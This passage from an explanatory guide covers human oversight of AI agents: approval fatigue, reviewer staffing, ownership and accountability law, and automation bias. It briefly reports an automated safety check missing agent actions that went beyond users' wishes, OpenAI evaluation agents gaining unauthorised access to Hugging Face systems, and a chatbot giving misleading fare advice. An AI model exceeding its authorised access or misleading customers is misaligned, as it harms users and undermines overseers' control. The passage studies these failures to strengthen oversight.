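*H* is the harm from a wrong decision, which seldom equals the value of the claim. If the agent's typical error changes a payment by a fifth, a claim has to reach about £4,975 before the error costs £995. The insurer's £1,000 limit would be roughly right only if errors usually involved the whole claim. But wrongly refusing an £800 claim can do more than £800 of harm to a family that can't afford to dry out its kitchen, so an insurer that counts only its own losses will review too few refusals.

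The formula assumes that a false override does as much harm as the AI's own error, which is too pessimistic if policyholders quickly get false overrides reversed. It also ignores the cost of waiting. If each wait did £10 of extra water damage on average, the real cost of a review would be £14 and the break-even figure would rise to £3,483. The formula compares a gate only with having no check, so a gate that passes may still be worse value than an automated check or a sample audit.

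The values of *p*, *d* and *f* have to come from measurement. A manager who guesses them will probably guess a high catch rate.

### When approval becomes a habit

The catch rate can fall as the number of requests grows. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which measured its own product and had a commercial interest in the result.

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic first found that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The company therefore ran an experiment in which the right answer was known.

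In one experiment, 1,053 professional testers were hired through a research firm for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which it would never have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The automated check blocked the same command in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

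The testers worked in a supplied environment and had less to lose than developers with their own code, so real users might do better. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The 13.6% figure may not apply to other work, but the fall during a session should concern anyone who plans to give the same people hundreds of cases a day. If the insurer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of the agent's errors and the other starting values stayed the same, the gate would never pay for itself.

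The reviewers stopped only 6 of the dangerous commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. An organisation that pays a tired reviewer to back up a good automated check may get almost no extra protection.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent now continues unless the check blocks an action, and it returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By June, 62% of users had already, at some point, turned off all the prompts or told the software to stop asking about commands.

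In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automated check missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. The company accepts that the check may be worse than manual review for someone who really does examine every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

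Users treated larger questions differently, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Some of those rejections must have been changes of mind, so the figure doesn't measure how often users caught mistakes, but they clearly weren't approving plans automatically. It may be better to ask for one decision about a plan than for fifty about its steps. After a storm, for example, a senior reviewer at the insurer could approve the agent's method for pricing roof tiles before the agent used it to settle 300 claims.

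Anthropic's earlier study, from February 2026, found that people also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing approvals with live monitoring.

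That seems plausible, but the study doesn't show that they caught more errors. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, and experienced users may give the agent harder work. Many interruptions also had nothing to do with mistakes. In 17%, for example, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people in other fields may not be able to supervise this way.

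Reviewers with too much to check may also start choosing cases for themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 experienced graders 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 test answers, which left under 15 seconds for each. Most began by marking every answer again, found this unachievable and decided it would be better to check a subset. Some wanted to check full marks and zeros, where they expected the AI to do worst, and others wanted to check students whom an error might have failed. But all four groups also talked about finishing quickly and having fun, and two of them looked for the easiest answers to check for those reasons. A workshop with 12 people is limited evidence, but the insurer would be wise to choose the 60 claims its reviewers have time for, rather than leave the choice to them. It can rank the claims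 by how much harm a review is likely to prevent.

Requiring a person's signature does not ensure careful review, as the American health insurer Cigna shows. Its PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis, and sent mismatches to company doctors. It was not an AI agent. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months of 2022 the doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate the refusals took about 100 hours in total, whereas spending one minute on each would have taken about 5,000 hours.

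Cigna disputed the report, saying that the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Patients sued in California that July, and in 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. A California law that took effect in January 2025 allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. But Cigna's doctors were qualified too, and requiring qualified reviewers doesn't guarantee that they read the files. A record of how long each file stayed open would have been better evidence of whether they did.

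### How many reviewers a gate needs

Suppose the invented insurer decides to give all 400 of the larger claims a real review. They arrive over a six-hour reviewing day, which makes 66.7 an hour. A review takes 6 minutes, so one person can do 10 an hour. Dividing 66.7 by 10 gives 6.67 reviewers, so seven would seem to be enough.

They would be enough if claims arrived at even intervals and every review took exactly 6 minutes. In practice, five claims may arrive together and the next may need 20 minutes. The Erlang C formula, which call centres still use, estimates how long cases wait when arrivals and review times vary like this. The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked it out for telephone exchanges about a century ago.

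The formula starts from the workload *a*, which is arrivals per hour divided by the number one reviewer can handle per hour. Here it is 66.7 ÷ 10 = 6.67. With *n* reviewers, the chance that a new claim finds all of them busy is

*C* = *B* ÷ (*S* + *B*), where *B* = (*a*ⁿ ÷ *n*!) × *n* ÷ (*n* − *a*)

*S* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and *n*! means *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. Each term in *S* represents how often exactly *k* reviewers are busy and no claim is waiting. *B* represents how often every reviewer is busy. *C* is therefore the share of the time when a new claim has to wait.

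The average wait is *C* divided by the team's spare capacity. Seven reviewers can handle 70 claims an hour, which leaves spare capacity of 3.3 claims an hour. *C* is 0.86, so the average wait is 0.86 ÷ 3.3 = 0.26 hours, or about 15 minutes. An eighth reviewer raises spare capacity to 13.3 claims an hour and lowers *C* to 0.53, so the wait falls to 2.4 minutes.

| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait with 20% more claims |
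|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | About 15 minutes | The queue keeps growing |
| 8 | 83% | 2.4 minutes | The queue keeps growing |
| 9 | 74% | 0.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 0.3 minutes | 1.2 minutes |

Removing one of eight reviewers who are busy 83% of the time would make the average wait more than six times as long, even though a manager might think the team could spare someone.

The last column covers a busy week, with 20% more claims. Eight reviewers can handle exactly the 80 claims that arrive each hour, but the queue still grows for as long as the surge lasts, because the team can't make up the time reviewers spend idle in quiet minutes. Seven reviewers would fall behind by about 10 claims an hour and finish the day with around 60 still waiting.

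The insurer might reasonably accept a fifteen-minute wait, which is short for an insurance claim. The greater danger is that reviewers may rush when they see a queue. If eight reviewers cut each review from 6 minutes to 5, they can handle 96 claims an hour, which is enough to absorb the surge. But the waiting times would not show whether they had stopped reading the plumbers' bills. The insurer should therefore track the time per review as well as the length of the queue, and check the reviewers' work if they suddenly speed up.

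Spare capacity also costs money. At £4 for 6 minutes, a reviewer costs £40 an hour. Eight reviewers for six hours cost £1,920, which is £4.80 for each of the 400 claims. Using £4.80 instead of £4 in the gate formula raises the break-even harm from £995 to £1,194.

Erlang C assumes that claims arrive independently and at a steady average rate. That assumption may not hold if the insurer lets its agent work overnight. If 100 claims were waiting in the morning, eight reviewers who could together handle 13.3 extra claims an hour would need about seven and a half hours to clear them, which is longer than their working day.

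### When every request arrives at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had a form of approval gate for this situation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, then wait for an answer.

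The arrangement worked at first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Waymo (2026) reported in its filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates the effect of the backlog. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation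 Authority's (SFCTA) account of a city hearing.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. A gate like this can work for years because the requests come from separate cars with separate problems. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once, which Erlang C assumes won't happen. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. That may be ample on a normal day. At the hearing in March, the company declined to give the ratio or to say when it would increase its capacity.

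The changes Waymo described to the regulator mostly reduce the need for reviewers. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a power cut. This gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests, and staff make one decision about the area instead of hundreds about single junctions.

After Waymo cars were involved in gridlock on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked California for tougher rules on how driverless cars operate in emergencies and at large events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety staff had not worked as designed. The July gridlock and the December backlog may have had different causes, but both times the city needed a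 way to move the cars when the normal arrangements failed.

For every action that needs a person's approval, an organisation has to decide what the AI should do if nobody answers. Waiting is usually safe for a software change, but a car that waits in a junction blocks the road, and a family may have water coming through the ceiling while it waits for an insurer. The invented insurer could let its agent make a £500 emergency payment whenever a claim has waited for more than a day, and leave the rest for the reviewer.

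A storm would cause a surge of claims at the insurer, as the power cut caused a surge of requests at Waymo, because thousands of roofs would leak on the same night. The insurer can write its rules for a surge in advance. For example, if more than 80 claims an hour reach the gate, the reviewers take the ones where an error would do most harm, and the agent's limit rises to £2,000 for seven days. The payment system should then lower the limit automatically, so that nobody has to remember to do it.

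## Assigning an owner with the authority to act

Limits, gates and surge rules need someone who can change them when they stop working. Many organisations leave this to a department or a committee, or assume that whoever installed the AI is still looking after it. Naming one owner is safer. That owner needs other people to maintain the system, review its work and check that the whole arrangement does what it should.

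### Four roles that organisations often merge

At the invented insurer, the claims manager is the natural owner, because the agent's results are settled claims. The owner decides what the agent is for, how much it may do alone and when it must stop. The technical maintainer, an engineer in the IT department, keeps the agent running and tests any change before installing it. Reviewers decide individual claims. The independent checker, perhaps from the risk department, tests whether the agent works properly and the people around it are doing their jobs, and reports to somebody other than the owner.

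Problems start when one person does two of these jobs. An engineer who is both maintainer and owner has to decide what counts as a fair payment for a ruined carpet, and may judge the agent mainly by whether it is running. If managers treat a reviewer as the owner, the reviewer answers for instructions that only other people can edit. A claims manager who also does the independent checking has to judge whether the savings in their own budget are real.

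The US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls the checker's work "effective challenge". Under the guidance, checkers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior risk analyst may be expert and independent and still be unable to get a claims manager to change anything. The guidance also bases the quality of checking on its rigour rather than on which department does it. A small company could therefore borrow a checker from another team, provided that the owner doesn't decide the checker's pay.

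The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar division of work at PwC Singapore, a professional services firm, for an AI system that drafts sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the system suits its purpose and that people are overseeing it. A technology risk team advises on controls, a unit called the AI Factory builds, maintains and monitors the system, and the specialists who use the drafts review and approve them. Because the AI Factory monitors its own system, nobody in this list independently checks the results, although the firm's wider governance may cover that. This is probably enough for a first draft that a specialist will rewrite, but an agent that pays claims needs more oversight.

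### A responsibility table for the insurer

The insurer could divide the work like this:

| Task | Owner | Maintainer | Reviewers | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the agent's limits and instructions | Decides | Tests and installs the change | Report limits that don't work | Compares the live settings with the map |
| Settle a larger claim | Chooses which claims need review | Keeps the queue working | Decide | Rechecks a sample |
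| Look for faults across many claims | Reads the figures every week | Supplies the figures | Report repeated errors | Tests whether the figures are right |
| Pause the agent | May do so | May do so | Senior reviewer on shift may do so | May do so |
| Restart the agent | Decides, and records why | Confirms the repair | Report whether new cases look right | Has to agree |
| Answer to policyholders and regulators | Answers | Supplies the records | Explain their own decisions | Reports findings to the board |

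The checker can block a restart but can't order one, so the decision stays with the owner. The payments analyst on duty should also be able to pause the agent.

In practice the column headings would carry names, deputies and telephone numbers. An organisational chart is no substitute, because it shows who reports to whom but not whether a reviewer may stop the agent. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies preparing for the EU's rules on oversight often assume that such a chart is enough.

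Three questions will usually show whether a table like this one describes a real arrangement.

### Who may stop the system tonight?

Suppose that at 11 pm on a Saturday an alert shows the agent paying one plumber forty times an hour. The analyst on duty sees it, but the claims manager, who owns the agent, is on a four-hour flight. If only the owner may stop the agent, it will make another 160 payments of £500 before the plane lands, a total of £80,000. If the analyst pauses the agent and turns out to be wrong, some genuine claims will wait until Sunday morning.

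A mistaken pause usually does little harm, so the insurer should let several people order one. It should also promise in writing not to penalise anyone who pauses the agent in good faith. Otherwise the analyst, despite having the authority, may prefer to wait for the claims manager. To test the arrangement, someone can ring the number in the table one Saturday night and ask whoever answers to show how they would pause the agent.

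Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it, because the person who repaired the fault may be the only one who thinks it was the whole problem. OpenAI has had to reconsider how it restarts evaluations since its agents, during one of them, gained unauthorised access to systems run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that repairing one service can become reason enough to continue, without anybody asking what the failure means for the whole evaluation. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to be able to demand wider changes and withhold approval for a restart, and wants the company to record its reasons whenever it goes ahead. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop evaluations and who can authorise restarting them.

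### Who pays for the stoppage?

An owner with the authority to stop a system may have a strong financial reason not to. In the earlier example, the agent underpays 300 water damage claims a day by £32 each, or £9,600 in total. If the claims manager pauses the agent for water damage only, people have to settle those claims by hand. At 15 minutes a claim and £40 an hour, this takes 75 hours and costs £3,000 a day.

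The pause is clearly worthwhile for the policyholders, but it looks like a loss in the claims department's accounts. Each day, the department pays out the £9,600 it had been wrongly keeping and spends £3,000 on the extra work, so its figures get worse by £12,600 a day. A manager with a monthly savings target would be under pressure to ask for one more week of data.

The insurer can remove much of this pressure by charging stoppages to a central budget and recording suspected underpayments as debts from the day somebody reports them. It should also decide in advance where the 75 hours will come from. If the claims handlers who used to do this work have left, the owner has little real power to stop the agent, because stopping it would leave 300 households a day with nobody to settle their claims.

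### Who takes over when the owner leaves?

Agents keep running after their owners change jobs. Suppose the insurer has 40 AI systems and 15% of its managers move each year. If nobody updates the records, after two years about 11 of the 40 systems (1 − 0.85² ≈ 28%) will be listed under someone who has moved, and their alerts may still be going to a closed mailbox.

IMDA recommends giving every agent its own identity in the organisation's computer systems and tying this to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The organisation should track these identities in a central register and remove those that nobody needs. For an important system, a person is a better choice than a department, because when a person resigns, the organisation has a reason to ask who will look after the agent.

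The insurer could go further and link the register to its staff records, so that a manager's resignation flags every agent they own for review. Switching those agents off automatically would be risky because policyholders may be waiting for payment. Instead, ownership could pass immediately to the departing manager's boss, who would have two weeks to name a successor or retire the system. The successor needs the map, a list of known faults and the authority to act on them. Without the list, they will probably learn about those faults from complaints.

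British financial firms already have to plan for an accountable executive's absence. The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives answerable for defined parts of a business, and its "12-week rule" lets someone cover an unexpected absence before regulators have approved them. The consultancy guide *SM&CR Phase 1 Reform* reports that reforms in April 2026 made the rule more flexible and relaxed the deadlines for Statements of Responsibility, the documents that record what each executive answers for.

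It is hard to know how many AI systems have no owner. Companies that sell AI software often publish surveys on the subject, and they have a commercial interest in alarming results. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) is a TechRadar story tagged with the name of the software company Dataiku. Its headline figure doesn't measure ownership, since incidents can happen whether or not a system has an owner, and "gone rogue" could cover anything from a badly worded email to a deleted database. An organisation will learn more by counting its own systems and asking each named owner whether they know they are the owner.

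### One accountable person, or several?

When several people oversee an agent, each may leave a duty to the others, as in the hiring example. A single accountable owner has a reason to ask awkward questions before the agent goes live, because they can't blame anyone else afterwards. Reviewers also know whom to tell about a repeated error.

A common objection is that this makes managers answer for technology they don't fully understand. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that firms have told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) this is unduly burdensome, but the FCA thinks it reasonable to expect some understanding from senior managers. Finn, Stringer and Nakvi add in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the British regime has never required senior managers to perform every activity personally. This seems right for most failures,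 since the claims manager can notice that nobody has checked a water damage payment since the spring without knowing how a language model works.

The objection is stronger when the fault begins outside the company. If the supplier updates the model overnight and the agent starts misreading handwritten bills, the claims manager neither made the change nor knew about it. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, call this distributed causation, meaning that no single actor controlled everything that led to the harm. Distributed causation is the main reason for sharing responsibility between the company that builds a system and the one that deploys it.

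Singh argues that builders and deployers both remain responsible for keeping agents within limits, even when nobody foresaw what a particular agent would do. Singh objects to saying that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue", because this treats their autonomy as the cause and obscures the company's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. OpenAI had trained the agents to persist through difficult tasks and given them considerable freedom in how they approached the evaluation. The argument is persuasive, but it is easier to make here than in most cases because OpenAI had both built the models and run the evaluation, whereas the invented insurer and its supplier could each blame the other.

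When responsibility is shared, the customer usually suffers most. Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal dealt with a small example in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time, but another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

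Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, a total of C$812.02.

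This was a small claim, so other courts don't have to follow the decision. The airline gave no details of how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal didn't need to consider whether an outside supplier should share the cost. But the reasoning would apply well to the invented insurer. A policyholder who receives £608 instead of £640 has a contract with the insurer and shouldn't have to find out who trained the model.

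The two arguments can be reconciled. The insurer should answer to its customers for everything the agent does, and the claims manager should answer for the agent inside the company. The insurer can use its contract to hold the supplier to its share. IMDA advises organisations to settle obligations such as security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. The claims manager would also want advance notice of every model update and access to the supplier's logs when something goes wrong. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, in which case it should let the agent do less.

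### When the nearest person takes the blame

Naming a person as responsible can also go wrong, because they may take the blame when an automated system fails even though they had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Blaming the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that chose it. The person is usually whoever was nearest to the failure, such as a pilot, a machine operator or a reviewer.

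Suppose the insurer's agent prices a £14,000 fire claim under last year's policy, and a reviewer approves it. The log records the reviewer's name and the approval time, but not that the team had only 54 seconds per claim that day or that the agent's summary left out the policy's dates. An investigator relying only on the log would conclude that the reviewer had been careless, and the insurer might send the reviewer on a course. The agent would make the same mistake the following week, and a different reviewer would approve it.

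Medsker and Virmani argue that there is a similar unfairness behind many supposedly autonomous systems. These systems often depend on people who correct them out of sight, such as data annotators, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Calling the system autonomous hides their work while leaving them exposed to liability. Medsker and Virmani don't measure how often such workers take the blame.

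An organisation can look for moral crumple zones in its own table by comparing what each person answers for with what they could have changed in the time they had. If the reviewers had 54 seconds because the claims manager sent them more claims than they could read, the claims manager should answer for that. But a reviewer who had six minutes and a clear summary, and still didn't open the plumber's bill, has made their own mistake.

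Amazon's outages in March 2026 show how much the choice of explanation matters. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Internal documents described a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes" to its software. Amazon replied that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the root cause was not faulty AI-written code but an engineer following inaccurate advice that an AI agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

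If AI-assisted changes were failing as a group, an inquiry should question the owner of the coding tools and the managers who encouraged their use. If the cause was one piece of bad advice, as Amazon says, it should question the engineer first. But even then, somebody had left the wiki out of date, and somebody had let an agent give advice based on it. An inquiry that looked only at the engineer's actions would leave both problems unfixed.

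Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to review AI-assisted changes before they reach the website. If the internal documents were right about the trend, this addresses more of the problem than Amazon's public explanation did. But if the engineers have more changes than they can read, the new rule will mainly shift blame for the next outage to someone more senior.

### What laws and supervisors require

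The most important rules for a British insurer are those of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which was introduced in 2016 in response to the financial crisis and covers insurers as well as banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisory arm, says in its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) that the regime is meant to ensure that the most senior decision-makers are accountable for their actions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that regulators can act against a senior manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules from "occurring or continuing". Because this covers breaches that continue, an executive who hears in March that an AI agent is underpaying people, and lets it run until June, would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

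The FCA has no plans for AI-specific rules, according to Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this "wait-and-see" approach. It recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance it expects from senior managers. Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026) notes that the committee's report also quoted the FCA's David Geale as saying that individuals are "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. Aveni sells compliance software, but it fairly complains that managers know they are responsible and have had little official explanation of what they must do about AI. The April reforms did not change managers' personal responsibility, and the FCA says it wants to keep "strong individual accountability" while making the regime more efficient.

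The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which builds a high-risk system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

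Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* calls the division of responsibility for automation bias asymmetric. The provider has to enable reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer employs those reviewers, who may be tired and have long queues.

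Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. The rules cover a system already in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Missing technical standards were part of the reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary its researchers keep up to date.

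If the invented insurer also sold policies in Ireland, it would have to decide whether its agent counts as high-risk. Annex III includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but doesn't mention household claims, so the agent may well fall outside both articles. The insurer should still write down its reasoning and have someone senior approve it. The IAPP finds that most teams have opinions about classification but few have written down a decision.

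The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the American guidance on model risk, the source of the account of effective challenge, on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. It asks for clear roles and attention to conflicts of interest, for example between the people who develop a model and those who validate it. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring it. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to use its existing risk management to decide what controls those systems need. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said a request for information on such systems would follow "in the near future". An American bank with a claims agent like the insurer's can borrow the guidance's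 principles, but can't treat them as rules written for agents.

Singapore's framework was written for agents from the start, though it is advisory. IMDA assigns responsibilities to four groups. Senior leaders set the goals and permitted uses, and product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set security requirements and try to break in, while users follow the policies and report problems. Under the framework's sensible delegation rule, people generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If the insurer's claims manager may approve payments of up to £50,000, the agent's limit can't exceed that figure unless someone with authority to make the larger payments signs off on it.

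## What reviewers miss and why

A reviewer with the right file, enough time to read it and full authority to reject it can still approve a mistake. Psychologists have studied why since the early 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits and more recently with breast scans and computer code. They have found four effects, all of which could influence one reviewer at the invented insurer in a single afternoon. People watch less closely when automation is reliable, and an automated suggestion can outweigh better evidence. People also overlook things they rarely see, and a figure seen early pulls their later judgments towards it.

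### Complacency when the automation usually works

Complacency means checking a system less than it needs because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, studied it with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for engine faults. The volunteers were supposed to notice any faults the system missed. The system always detected the same share of faults for some volunteers, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

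The volunteers noticed about 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when it was constant. The gap opened after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch for faults, they noticed them very well, and varying the reliability made no difference.

Complacency therefore seems to be partly a way of dividing attention between tasks. Someone with three tasks checks less often on the one that seems to be going well. If the insurer's reviewers also answer the phone, they will probably check the agent's work less as the weeks pass without a problem. Setting aside time when they only review claims may help more than telling them to concentrate.

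### Automation bias when the AI suggests an answer

Complacent reviewers don't check the evidence, but people can also see the right evidence and still follow the machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students monitor gauges in another simulated flight. One group had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response. This group knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

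When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who relied on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed about 65% of these recommendations. Psychologists call missing the event an omission error and following the wrong recommendation a commission error. At the insurer, a reviewer makes an omission error by overlooking a lapsed policy that the agent didn't mention. The reviewer makes a commission error by approving £14,000 because the agent proposed it, even though the bill on the screen is for £4,000.

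Trained professionals make the same mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
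|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI. The experiment also compared only right and wrong suggestions, so it can't show how well the radiologists would have done without one.

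A study published in July 2026 comes closer to real work. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers examined 60 cases without help, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. The readers were experienced, with a median of 14 years, according to *Automation bias in action*, an abstract by Taib, Partridge and colleagues that appears to describe the same study.

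The same readers coped much better with the tool's false alarms. On healthy scans that it had wrongly marked, they were right 39% of the time with the tool and 21% without it. A reviewer can examine a false alarm and reject it, but when the tool misses a cancer, the screen looks normal. The study was small and contained far more difficult cases than ordinary screening would, but the difference matters to anyone designing a review screen. If the insurer's agent marks suspicious claims, reviewers may correct many of its false marks but become worse at finding problems in the claims it leaves unmarked.

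Experience seems to give reviewers some protection against AI errors, though how much varies between studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI.

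A reviewer may also judge the evidence correctly and still approve the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors saw misleading estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they had categorised the scan correctly, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI. The insurer could ask reviewers both what they found in the file and whether they approve the payment, then check that the two answers agree.

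### Why rare errors are easy to miss

As an AI system improves, its reviewers see fewer mistakes and become more likely to miss each one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found this effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), where people searched for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

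The difference was even larger in a baggage-screening game, where players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

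Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the possibility that people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before they have finished looking. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. Both explanations would fit a reviewer who has approved many items in a row.

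If the invented insurer's agent is wrong in 1% of claims and its reviewers read 60 claims a day, they will see about three errors in a five-day week. Three people sharing the work would each see one a week. Nobody has shown that reading insurance claims produces the same miss rates as searching pictures of luggage, but the luggage figures can illustrate what happens when an agent improves:

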